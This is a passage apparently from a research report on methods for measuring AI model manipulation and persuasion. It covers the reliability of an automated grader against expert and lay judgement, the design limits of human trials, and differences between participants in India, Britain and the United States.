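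The count also depends on who makes it. The grader agreed with experts on about 95 percent of clear examples, but on a set of harder cases its accuracy against the judgement of two people was 57 percent. When experts reviewed a small number of these harder cases, their agreement with the grader was slight (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their agreement with laypeople was no better than chance (−0.05). If experts and laypeople cannot agree on whether a sentence appeals to fear, the list of cues leaves much of the definition unsettled.

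Human trials measure real reactions, but they do not distinguish persuasion from manipulation. The control group in these studies read one-sided cards, so the trials compare persuasive chats with persuasive text, not with neutral information. The health cards strengthened the views of 58 percent of readers, compared with only 17 percent for the finance cards, perhaps because the health cards were presented as reviews by other users. The health chats may therefore seem weak partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive.

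Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to act on them, so a trial that measured only beliefs would have been misleading about where the model had most influence. A trial on thousands of people is also too slow to repeat for every version of an assistant during training.
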